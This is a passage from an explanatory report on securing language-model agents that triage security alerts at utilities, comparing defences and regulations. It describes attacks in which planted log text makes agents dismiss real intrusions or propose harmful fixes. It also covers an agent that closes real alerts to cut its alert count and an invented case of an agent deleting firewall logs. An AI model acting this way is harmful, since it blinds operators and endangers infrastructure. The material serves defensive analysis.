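When the plan is written in advance, the operator can also check it before the agent acts. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) converts the plan into a map of every path it could take. A checking program then searches the map for violations of the operator's rules. A rule might require human approval before the agent isolates a machine, or require the agent to resolve or escalate every ticket it opens. If the program finds a violation, it returns the offending path so the planner can revise the plan.

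The researchers tested their method on seven unsafe plans for a SOC agent. It caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. One of the plans that the simplified CaMeL missed never isolated a compromised machine, so the researchers' method can detect harmful inaction as well as harmful action. But the researchers wrote the plans themselves and deliberately chose rules that CaMeL cannot easily express, so the test doesn't measure how often their method would help.

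A rule that requires isolation is useful only after someone has confirmed that the attack is real. For triage, the water utility could require a ticket for every serious alert, so that each leaves a record. But the checking program still could not determine whether an agent was right to resolve a ticket as a false alarm.

### Limits outside the model

An operator can restrict an agent's permissions so that some actions are impossible whatever the model outputs. The simplest restriction is read-only access, which prevents the agent from installing an attacker's software or isolating a server. Read-only access is more reliable than telling the model not to make changes, because some models in Shah's tests still issued dangerous commands after that instruction. However, the agent can still dismiss an attack or recommend a harmful fix that a person then applies.

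Koutidis and colleagues let the agent take only a short list of actions. The model can propose blocking an address, stopping a process, quarantining or deleting a file, disabling a user, or running a script that the operator has prepared. For each action, it supplies only the target, such as an address. Separate software checks the target's format, writes the command from a template and checks the result. This software also limits the number of actions per cycle and enforces a waiting period before repeating an action on the same target.

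They tested the system with 54 staged alerts, which led the model to propose 41 actions:

- For repeated password guessing, it correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times.
- For a malicious shell, it proposed stopping a process but gave the wrong kind of target, which the format check would have rejected.
- For the misuse of a valid account, it proposed blocking the attacker's address four times but never proposed disabling the account.

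The last mistake would let an intruder return from another address with the same password. The system carried out none of the 41 actions, all of which required human approval, so the test did not measure the consequences of live responses.

A format check does not show that the agent has chosen the right target. The address of the water utility's own network gateway is valid, and an agent in Nguyen's test blocked such a gateway. The utility would also need a list of machines that the agent may never block or isolate, including the server that supplies the operators' screens. The agent could not automatically isolate a listed machine if an intruder reached it, so the utility would need a person who could respond quickly.

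Time limits can make mistakes easier to survive. Suppose each isolation ends automatically after *T* hours, and the agent must then wait *C* hours before it can isolate the same machine again. Over a long period, even an attacker who misleads the agent at every opportunity can keep the machine disconnected for at most this share of the time:

*T* / (*T* + *C*)

With *T* at half an hour and *C* at two hours, the limit is 20%. Suppose the water utility's pumps stop whenever a particular server is disconnected and restart when it returns. The pumps deliver 100 cubic metres an hour and the town uses 40, so they need to run only 40% of the time. During a half-hour isolation, the town would use 20 of the tank's 400 cubic metres, which the pumps could replace before the next isolation. Without the waiting period, the agent could isolate the server again immediately each time, and the tank would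 be empty in ten hours.

A half-hour limit on isolation also helps a real intruder, who regains access when it expires unless someone extends it. The utility would also need to limit the total number of isolated machines, since an attacker could otherwise get one machine after another isolated. A timer cannot quickly undo a response that stops an industrial process.

A one-way link out of the OT network is a stricter limit. The hardware can send readings to the office network but cannot carry anything back, so neither an intruder there nor a misled agent can use it to send commands to a PLC. The agent also cannot request more data or isolate a machine on the OT side, and has only the readings the utility chose to export. The contractor would need another way to maintain the controllers, and a remote connection or portable drive would need its own protection.

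Such limits can also make failures easier to find. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a system for cloud engineering that combines identity checks, narrow permissions and isolation. In tests, every run ended in a verified deployment or a logged failure. For long records, the review recommends storing identifiers, labels, digital fingerprints and pointers to the originals instead of full copies, which are expensive at scale.

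### Human approval under a heavy load

Approval works best when requests are rare and the person has time to investigate. The electricity company's agent passes on about 209 alerts a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 35 hours, the work of more than four analysts on eight-hour shifts. With fewer analysts, the company would have to spend less time on each alert or leave some unread.

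People are also more likely to miss something they seldom see. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for targets in a simulated baggage-screening task. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Real attacks make up about 1 in 22 of the alerts that reach the company's analysts. The percentages may not transfer from searching images to reading alerts, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that a reviewer will catch every mistake.

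An attacker can also plan for human review. Pasquini and colleagues made their harmful fixes resemble common, valid repairs because a person might have to approve them. A request for approval would be safer if it showed the original record and marked the text that came from outsiders. The water utility's engineer could then see that the recommendation to install new software came from a username field.

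Requiring staff to approve the agent's actions does not help with alerts that the agent closes, because closing an alert does not send anyone an approval request. The company could have staff recheck a random sample of closed alerts, but few of those are real. In normal operation, the agent closes roughly 9,800 harmless alerts a day and about one real alert every two days. If staff rechecked 100 closed alerts a day, they would find a real one about every 200 days. If planted text suppressed 68% of the real alerts the agent would otherwise pass on, they would find one about every two weeks, but an intruder could still do serious damage in that time.

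Requiring approval for every action can also make the response too slow. Koutidis and colleagues' system took 19 to 58 seconds to turn an alert into a proposed action, but an engineer who is asleep could take far longer to approve it. The utility could let the agent briefly isolate ordinary office computers without approval, but require approval for any machine that the pumps or the operators' screens depend on.

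### Conventional detection in parallel

Conventional rules can protect against a misled agent if they alert a person directly. The outsider's note can mislead the water utility's agent into closing the 01:12 alert about a web server starting a shell, but the engineer will still get a call if the rule is set to call the engineer as well as alert the agent.

Suppose such rules catch 60% of intrusions at the electricity company, and planted text makes the agent dismiss 68% of all intrusions. If the rules and the agent fail independently, the company misses 27% of intrusions (0.68 × 0.4). The true figure could be higher, because an attacker who avoids well-known rules may also be better at writing convincing text. Both the rules and the agent miss attacks that leave no record.

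Rules that alert people directly have to be very specific. With 10 million events a day, a false-positive rate of one in a million would produce ten false alerts daily. The company would therefore choose only a few such rules, for events that are both dangerous and rare, and leave the rest to the agent.

Attackers can evade conventional detection tools too, and trained detectors still need limits on drift and retraining on disguised attacks. But conventional tools are worth keeping because text that manipulates a language model has no direct effect on a rule that does not interpret the text.

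### The defences compared

| Defence | Attack it addresses | Evidence | Cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace outsiders' text (AIOpsShield) | False explanations and orders in logs | Blocked all the original attacks on operations agents; no adaptive test | Setup after each relevant update; loss of text that may be evidence | Missed entry points, text from intruders inside the network, exploits hidden by the labels |
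| Injection filters | Obvious orders and known attack text | Caught 0% to 15% of false diagnoses; adaptive attacks beat most filters over 90% of the time | Extra model calls, delay, some blocked harmless text | Plausible explanations and rehearsed attacks |
| Separate planning from reading (CaMeL) | Planted text that adds harmful steps | Near-zero success for a fixed set of attacks, and zero with a separate data channel between agents | 13 to 22 percentage points of task success on industrial tasks | False verdicts and unforeseen investigative steps |
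| Check plans in advance (CaMeLoT) | Skipped approvals, wrong order, required steps left out | Caught seven of seven hand-written unsafe plans | Writing and maintaining rules; some safe plans blocked | A false verdict that follows every rule |
| Read-only access | Harmful changes by the agent | Follows from the permissions, if the operator enforces them | No automatic response | Dismissed attacks and harmful advice to staff |
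| Short action list and target checks | Arbitrary commands and malformed targets | Small staged test with no live responses | Fewer possible repairs | A permitted action against the wrong machine |
| Time and rate limits | Repeated or widespread isolation | Calculation for the water utility, not a field test | A real intruder may regain access | Damage before the limit takes effect |
| One-way link out of OT | Commands sent from the office network into OT | Follows from the hardware, if no other route exists | No remote control or extra queries through the link | False verdicts, other connections, portable drives |
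| Human approval | Harmful actions that a reviewer can recognise | People miss more rare targets in a visual search task; no test of the harmful fixes on reviewers | Staff time and slower response | Convincing fixes, tired reviewers, alerts closed without review |
| Conventional rules that alert people directly | Suppressed verdicts | Rules do not interpret planted prose, but attackers can evade some of them | More false alerts | Unrecorded activity and attacks that no rule covers |

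## What governments require and advise

Governments have published detailed advice on AI agents in critical infrastructure, but operators are not legally required to follow it. The binding rules in North America and the EU require many operators to manage cyber risk or monitor their networks, but set few conditions for AI that does the monitoring.

### Advice on industrial networks

The most specific advice is in the December 2025 principles on AI in operational technology. CISA and its partner agencies describe every action under the principles as voluntary. BP, Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks contributed to the document, and several of them sell network monitoring products.

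The fourth principle covers oversight and failsafes. The agencies prefer designs in which the OT network pushes data out to an AI system that has no standing connection back in. Data for the business network should travel one way, through a staging area that staff can audit. A one-way link out of the water utility's OT network would fit this advice, but it would prevent the agent from acting on the OT side.

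Where AI directly influences control, the agencies advise operators to add points at which a person can step in. A person could be asked to decide when a safety threshold is crossed, another sensor gives a conflicting reading or the state of the process changes. Operators should also know how often the system raises false alarms compared with how often real events occur, the base-rate problem that Axelsson described. Logs should identify the AI separately from human users, so that an investigator can tell whether the agent or an engineer disabled the contractor's account.

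The agencies recommend setting minimum levels of performance and safety. If the AI falls below them, the process should revert to conventional automation or manual control as a failsafe. They also advise operators to add AI failures to their incident plans, including how to bypass or replace the system. The water utility's plan could explain how to switch off the agent and reconnect a server it had wrongly isolated.

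The agencies recommend testing AI systems with simulated attacks and adding data poisoning and adversarial inputs to threat models. They acknowledge that international technical standards for AI mostly concern IT and that nobody has established whether tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for operational technology (OT).

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, published in April 2026 with four US government departments and agencies, is also voluntary. Zero trust means trusting no user or machine merely because of its location, and assuming that an intruder is already inside the network. The guide's advice on detection and response applies to monitoring agents whether or not they use AI.

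The guidance distinguishes two ways to detect abnormal behaviour. One is to learn a baseline from past activity, which works well in OT if the learning period includes every normal mode of operation. The other is to specify the range of valid behaviour in advance, as engineers do for simple safety systems. An intruder cannot shift a written specification by changing behaviour gradually, but someone must update it when the plant changes.

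CISA's zero-trust guide advises operators to decide before an incident when to disconnect systems and who may do it. An operator might shut down a process if an intruder reaches its safety network, but keep it running if the only compromised machine is an engineering workstation that is already disconnected. Security teams should agree with process staff which functions can continue during isolation, and for how long. An agent that isolates machines on its own would bypass that consultation unless the operator had settled those questions in advance.

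### Advice on AI agents in general

On 1 May 2026, cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI agents, according to a notice from CISA (2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) mainly concerns agents based on language models and sorts their risks into five categories.

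| Category | What can go wrong | How it could arise at the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals its credentials | An agent that only needs to read logs can also disable accounts |
| Design and configuration | Unvetted components, outdated permissions or weak separation between systems | The agent keeps a permission that the contractor granted for one repair |
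| Behaviour | The agent misreads its goal, finds a harmful shortcut or follows an attacker's text | The agent reduces the alert count by closing real alerts |
| Structural | An error spreads between connected agents and tools | A second agent treats the first one's mistaken verdict as fact |
| Accountability | Nobody can reconstruct why the agent acted | Staff cannot tell which record led the agent to isolate a server |

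The agencies recommend giving each agent the fewest privileges its task requires, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them. An agent should never change its own privileges. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval, because an agent that made this decision could exempt itself.

The agencies also want agents to run in isolated environments without write access to logs, and a person to review any request to delete log records. In one of their invented scenarios, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. Removing write access would prevent the agent from deleting the logs, but it would not stop telemetry injection, because the agent does not write the injected records.

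The broadest recommendation is to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This is hard to apply to monitoring, because closing a false alert about a failed login looks routine, but if the agent closes a real alert, an intruder may go unnoticed.

In the same month, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) suggested a larger role. It lists automated triage and running several response plans in parallel at machine speed among the possible uses of AI. People would still oversee high-impact decisions, and the AI could act alone only if the action was narrow, approved in advance and reversible. Briefly isolating an ordinary office computer could meet that test, but isolating the server that supplies the operators' screens probably would not, because reconnecting the server does not undo whatever happened to the pumps in the meantime.

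This second guide explicitly warns operators to protect log-reading AI systems against prompt injection. It also advises them to test each tool in their own environment, with noisy data, missing information and malicious activity, rather than rely on vendors' demonstrations. Its questions for vendors include how the product resists manipulation and what happens when the AI fails. The guide leaves operators to judge whether the answers are good enough.

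Advice can become binding if a buyer writes it into a contract. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the May guidance to influence US government purchasing rules (*American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, 2026). It also describes a proposed federal contract clause that would require AI suppliers to keep logs and other evidence for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data. If a small utility bought the same product, the supplier would have a similar duty to keep evidence for it only if the utility's own contract required it.

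### The North American grid standard

The clearest binding duty to monitor comes from CIP-015, a North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) security standard for the high-voltage grid. NERC's standards become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The Federal Register's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) records that FERC's order approving the first version of CIP-015 took effect on 2 September 2025.

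CIP-015-1 requires monitoring of traffic inside a protected grid network, where an intruder with a stolen password might move between machines. Earlier grid standards concentrated on the network's boundary. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025), the requirement covers all "high impact" grid systems, and those "medium impact" systems that outside networks can reach through routable connections. The regional electricity company would have to comply if it ran a large control centre, but not if all its systems were low impact. The standard does not apply to the water utility.

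A covered company must collect data on its internal network traffic, detect anomalies in it, and evaluate those anomalies to decide what to do. It must also retain the relevant data and protect it against unauthorised deletion or change. The standard lets the company choose its detection method, which could be rules, a trained detector, a language-model agent or a combination.

Sources give different deadlines for complying with CIP-015-1. Forescout's *NERC CIP Standards CIP-015-01 Is Here Time for Monitoring* gives 2 September 2028, exactly three years after FERC's order took effect. Under NERC's draft implementation plan (2024), the requirement starts on the first day of the first calendar quarter after those three years, which would be 1 October 2028. Brooks gives the same date in *NERC CIP-015-1 Is Approved*. Many companies have two more years, according to Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes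 New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems*, so some deadlines will fall in October 2030.

FERC also found a gap in the first version of the standard. NERC's *Project 2025-02 Internal Network Security Monitoring Standard Revision* explains that FERC ordered NERC to extend the standard to systems outside the protected boundary that control or monitor electronic and physical access. NERC had until 1 September 2026 to submit the revision. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* reports that FERC has approved it, and that NERC's drafting team also added shared computing infrastructure, such as virtualisation platforms.

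### European law

The EU's NIS2 directive took effect in January 2023 and covers cyber security in energy, transport, drinking water and other sectors. It binds operators through national laws, which member states had to pass by 17 October 2024. In May 2025 the European Commission was still pressing 19 of the 27 states to finish. The directive generally applies to organisations with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in annual turnover and balance-sheet total, so the small utility in the example might fall outside it even if it were in Europe.

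Operators under NIS2 must manage their cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and have procedures to assess whether their security measures work. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The directive's introductory text encourages operators to consider using AI and machine learning to improve their security, where appropriate. A regulator could use the assessment duty to ask whether an agent resists planted text, but the directive does not specify such a test.

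The EU AI Act of 2024 requires "high-risk" AI systems to withstand attempts to manipulate them, including data poisoning and adversarial inputs, where those risks are relevant. These systems must also record events automatically, and organisations that use them generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. The high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

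Recital 55 of the Act, however, says that components intended solely for cyber security should not count as safety components. A monitoring agent that only looks for attacks would therefore probably fall outside this high-risk category, even if its mistakes could cut operators off from their pumps. But a recital guides the interpretation of a law and is not binding, and the Act's definition of a safety component includes one whose failure endangers people or property. An agent that can isolate industrial machines might therefore still count as a safety component.

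The exemption is also less certain if the agent has a second purpose. The recital gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example of safety components. The vendor of the water utility's agent could argue that its purpose was cyber security if it checked pressure readings only for signs of tampering. That argument would be much weaker if the vendor also marketed the agent as a way to warn of burst pipes, because a product's intended purpose under the Act depends partly on its instructions and marketing.

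The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by what they are for, and autonomy alone does not put a system in this category. Crowell & Moring write that the Act classifies certain systems, "including high-autonomy agents", as high-risk, which could mislead an operator.

The high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. They were due to apply to the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Even an agent that counts as a safety component will therefore not have to meet the manipulation requirement before December 2027.

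Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models already have separate duties, including adversarial testing for large-scale risks. They test the model before an operator connects it to a particular set of logs and tools, so the tests do not measure how often planted text would change a verdict at the electricity company.

### A duty to monitor without a test of the monitor

Monitoring rules that don't mention agents can still encourage operators to adopt them. Suppose the internal traffic data that the electricity company collects under CIP-015 produces 300 new alerts a day. At ten minutes each, analysts would need 50 hours a day to evaluate them, or about six eight-hour shifts. An agent would do it for about $33 a day at the price of Tsegai and colleagues' AIDA design. The company still has to show that it evaluates anomalies, so the agent is an attractive way to comply.

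An auditor could confirm that the company collects the data, has a documented process for evaluating anomalies and protects the records from alteration. The company could pass all three checks even if its agent calls an attack harmless whenever a log entry contains a convincing maintenance note. The attacker would not have altered any protected record, because the note was already in the traffic when the system recorded it.

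| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Requirement to test a monitoring agent against manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-015-1 | Approved; first compliance date 1 October 2028 | None |
| NIS2 | In force through national laws | No specific test, but operators must assess whether their security measures work |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Apply to critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027 | Systems must resist manipulation, but agents used solely for cyber security are probably exempt |

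There is a reasonable case for leaving the choice of method to operators. A rule that prescribed one kind of detector could prevent them from adopting a better one, and a fixed list of test attacks would soon be out of date. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks showed that a good result on such a list can mean little.

A regulator could instead require a type of test and let independent testers choose the attacks. The testers would replay recorded intrusions with and without planted text, adapt the text to the agent, and report how far the detection rate fell. This would cost more than checking documents, and small operators would probably need vendors to share the cost.

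### The dispute over the pace of adoption

Governments that encourage AI in cyber defence mainly argue that attackers are already using it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that AI shortens the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation, and that defenders who rely on manual work struggle to investigate every threat. In May 2026, China released a policy on AI agents that Crowell & Moring describes as combining safety principles with rapid adoption.

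Anthropic made a similar case in its report on the 2025 espionage campaign. It argued that the abilities attackers had misused also made Claude valuable for defence, and encouraged security teams to try AI in their security operations centres. Anthropic sells Claude, so it would profit if they did.

The AI Now Institute wants governments and other organisations to reconsider using AI agents for cyber defence in critical infrastructure. It argues that language models cannot reliably separate untrusted data from instructions, and that developers cannot fix this in the model because it results from how these models work. Limiting an agent's autonomy would reduce the risk but not remove it.

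The institute also advises against any agent that reads untrusted data if its output informs decisions critical to security or safety, even if the agent cannot run commands. This would rule out most language-model monitoring agents, including one that only writes reports for the water utility's engineer. The advice might not apply to a trained detector that scores pump readings, because the institute's argument concerns agents based on language models.

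This conclusion is broader than the institute's own experiment, Friendly Fire, which tested coding agents and gave no success rate. The experiments with planted log entries support the concern about verdicts more directly. They do not show that every design must fail, but even CaMeL allows false verdicts. This is the institute's strongest reason for objecting to agents that only advise.

The argument for speed shows that defenders need to work faster, but a faster agent helps only if its verdicts stay reliable when attackers try to mislead it. The Australian guide illustrates the benefits with an invented security operations centre whose AI reduces false alarms and response times, and gives no measurements from a real one.

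The two sides agree on some limits. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. They also suggest considering simpler solutions first, such as eliminating low-value repetitive work. For example, the electricity company could remove rules that have never produced a useful alert before buying an agent to read their output.

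The government guidance and the AI Now Institute disagree most about how much human review can accomplish. The guidance relies on people to check important outputs and approve high-impact actions, although the Australian agency lists overreliance on AI and "oversight fatigue" among the risks. The AI Now Institute expects that reviewers under time pressure will trust the agent or approve its requests without examining them, so it does not consider human approval a sufficient safeguard.
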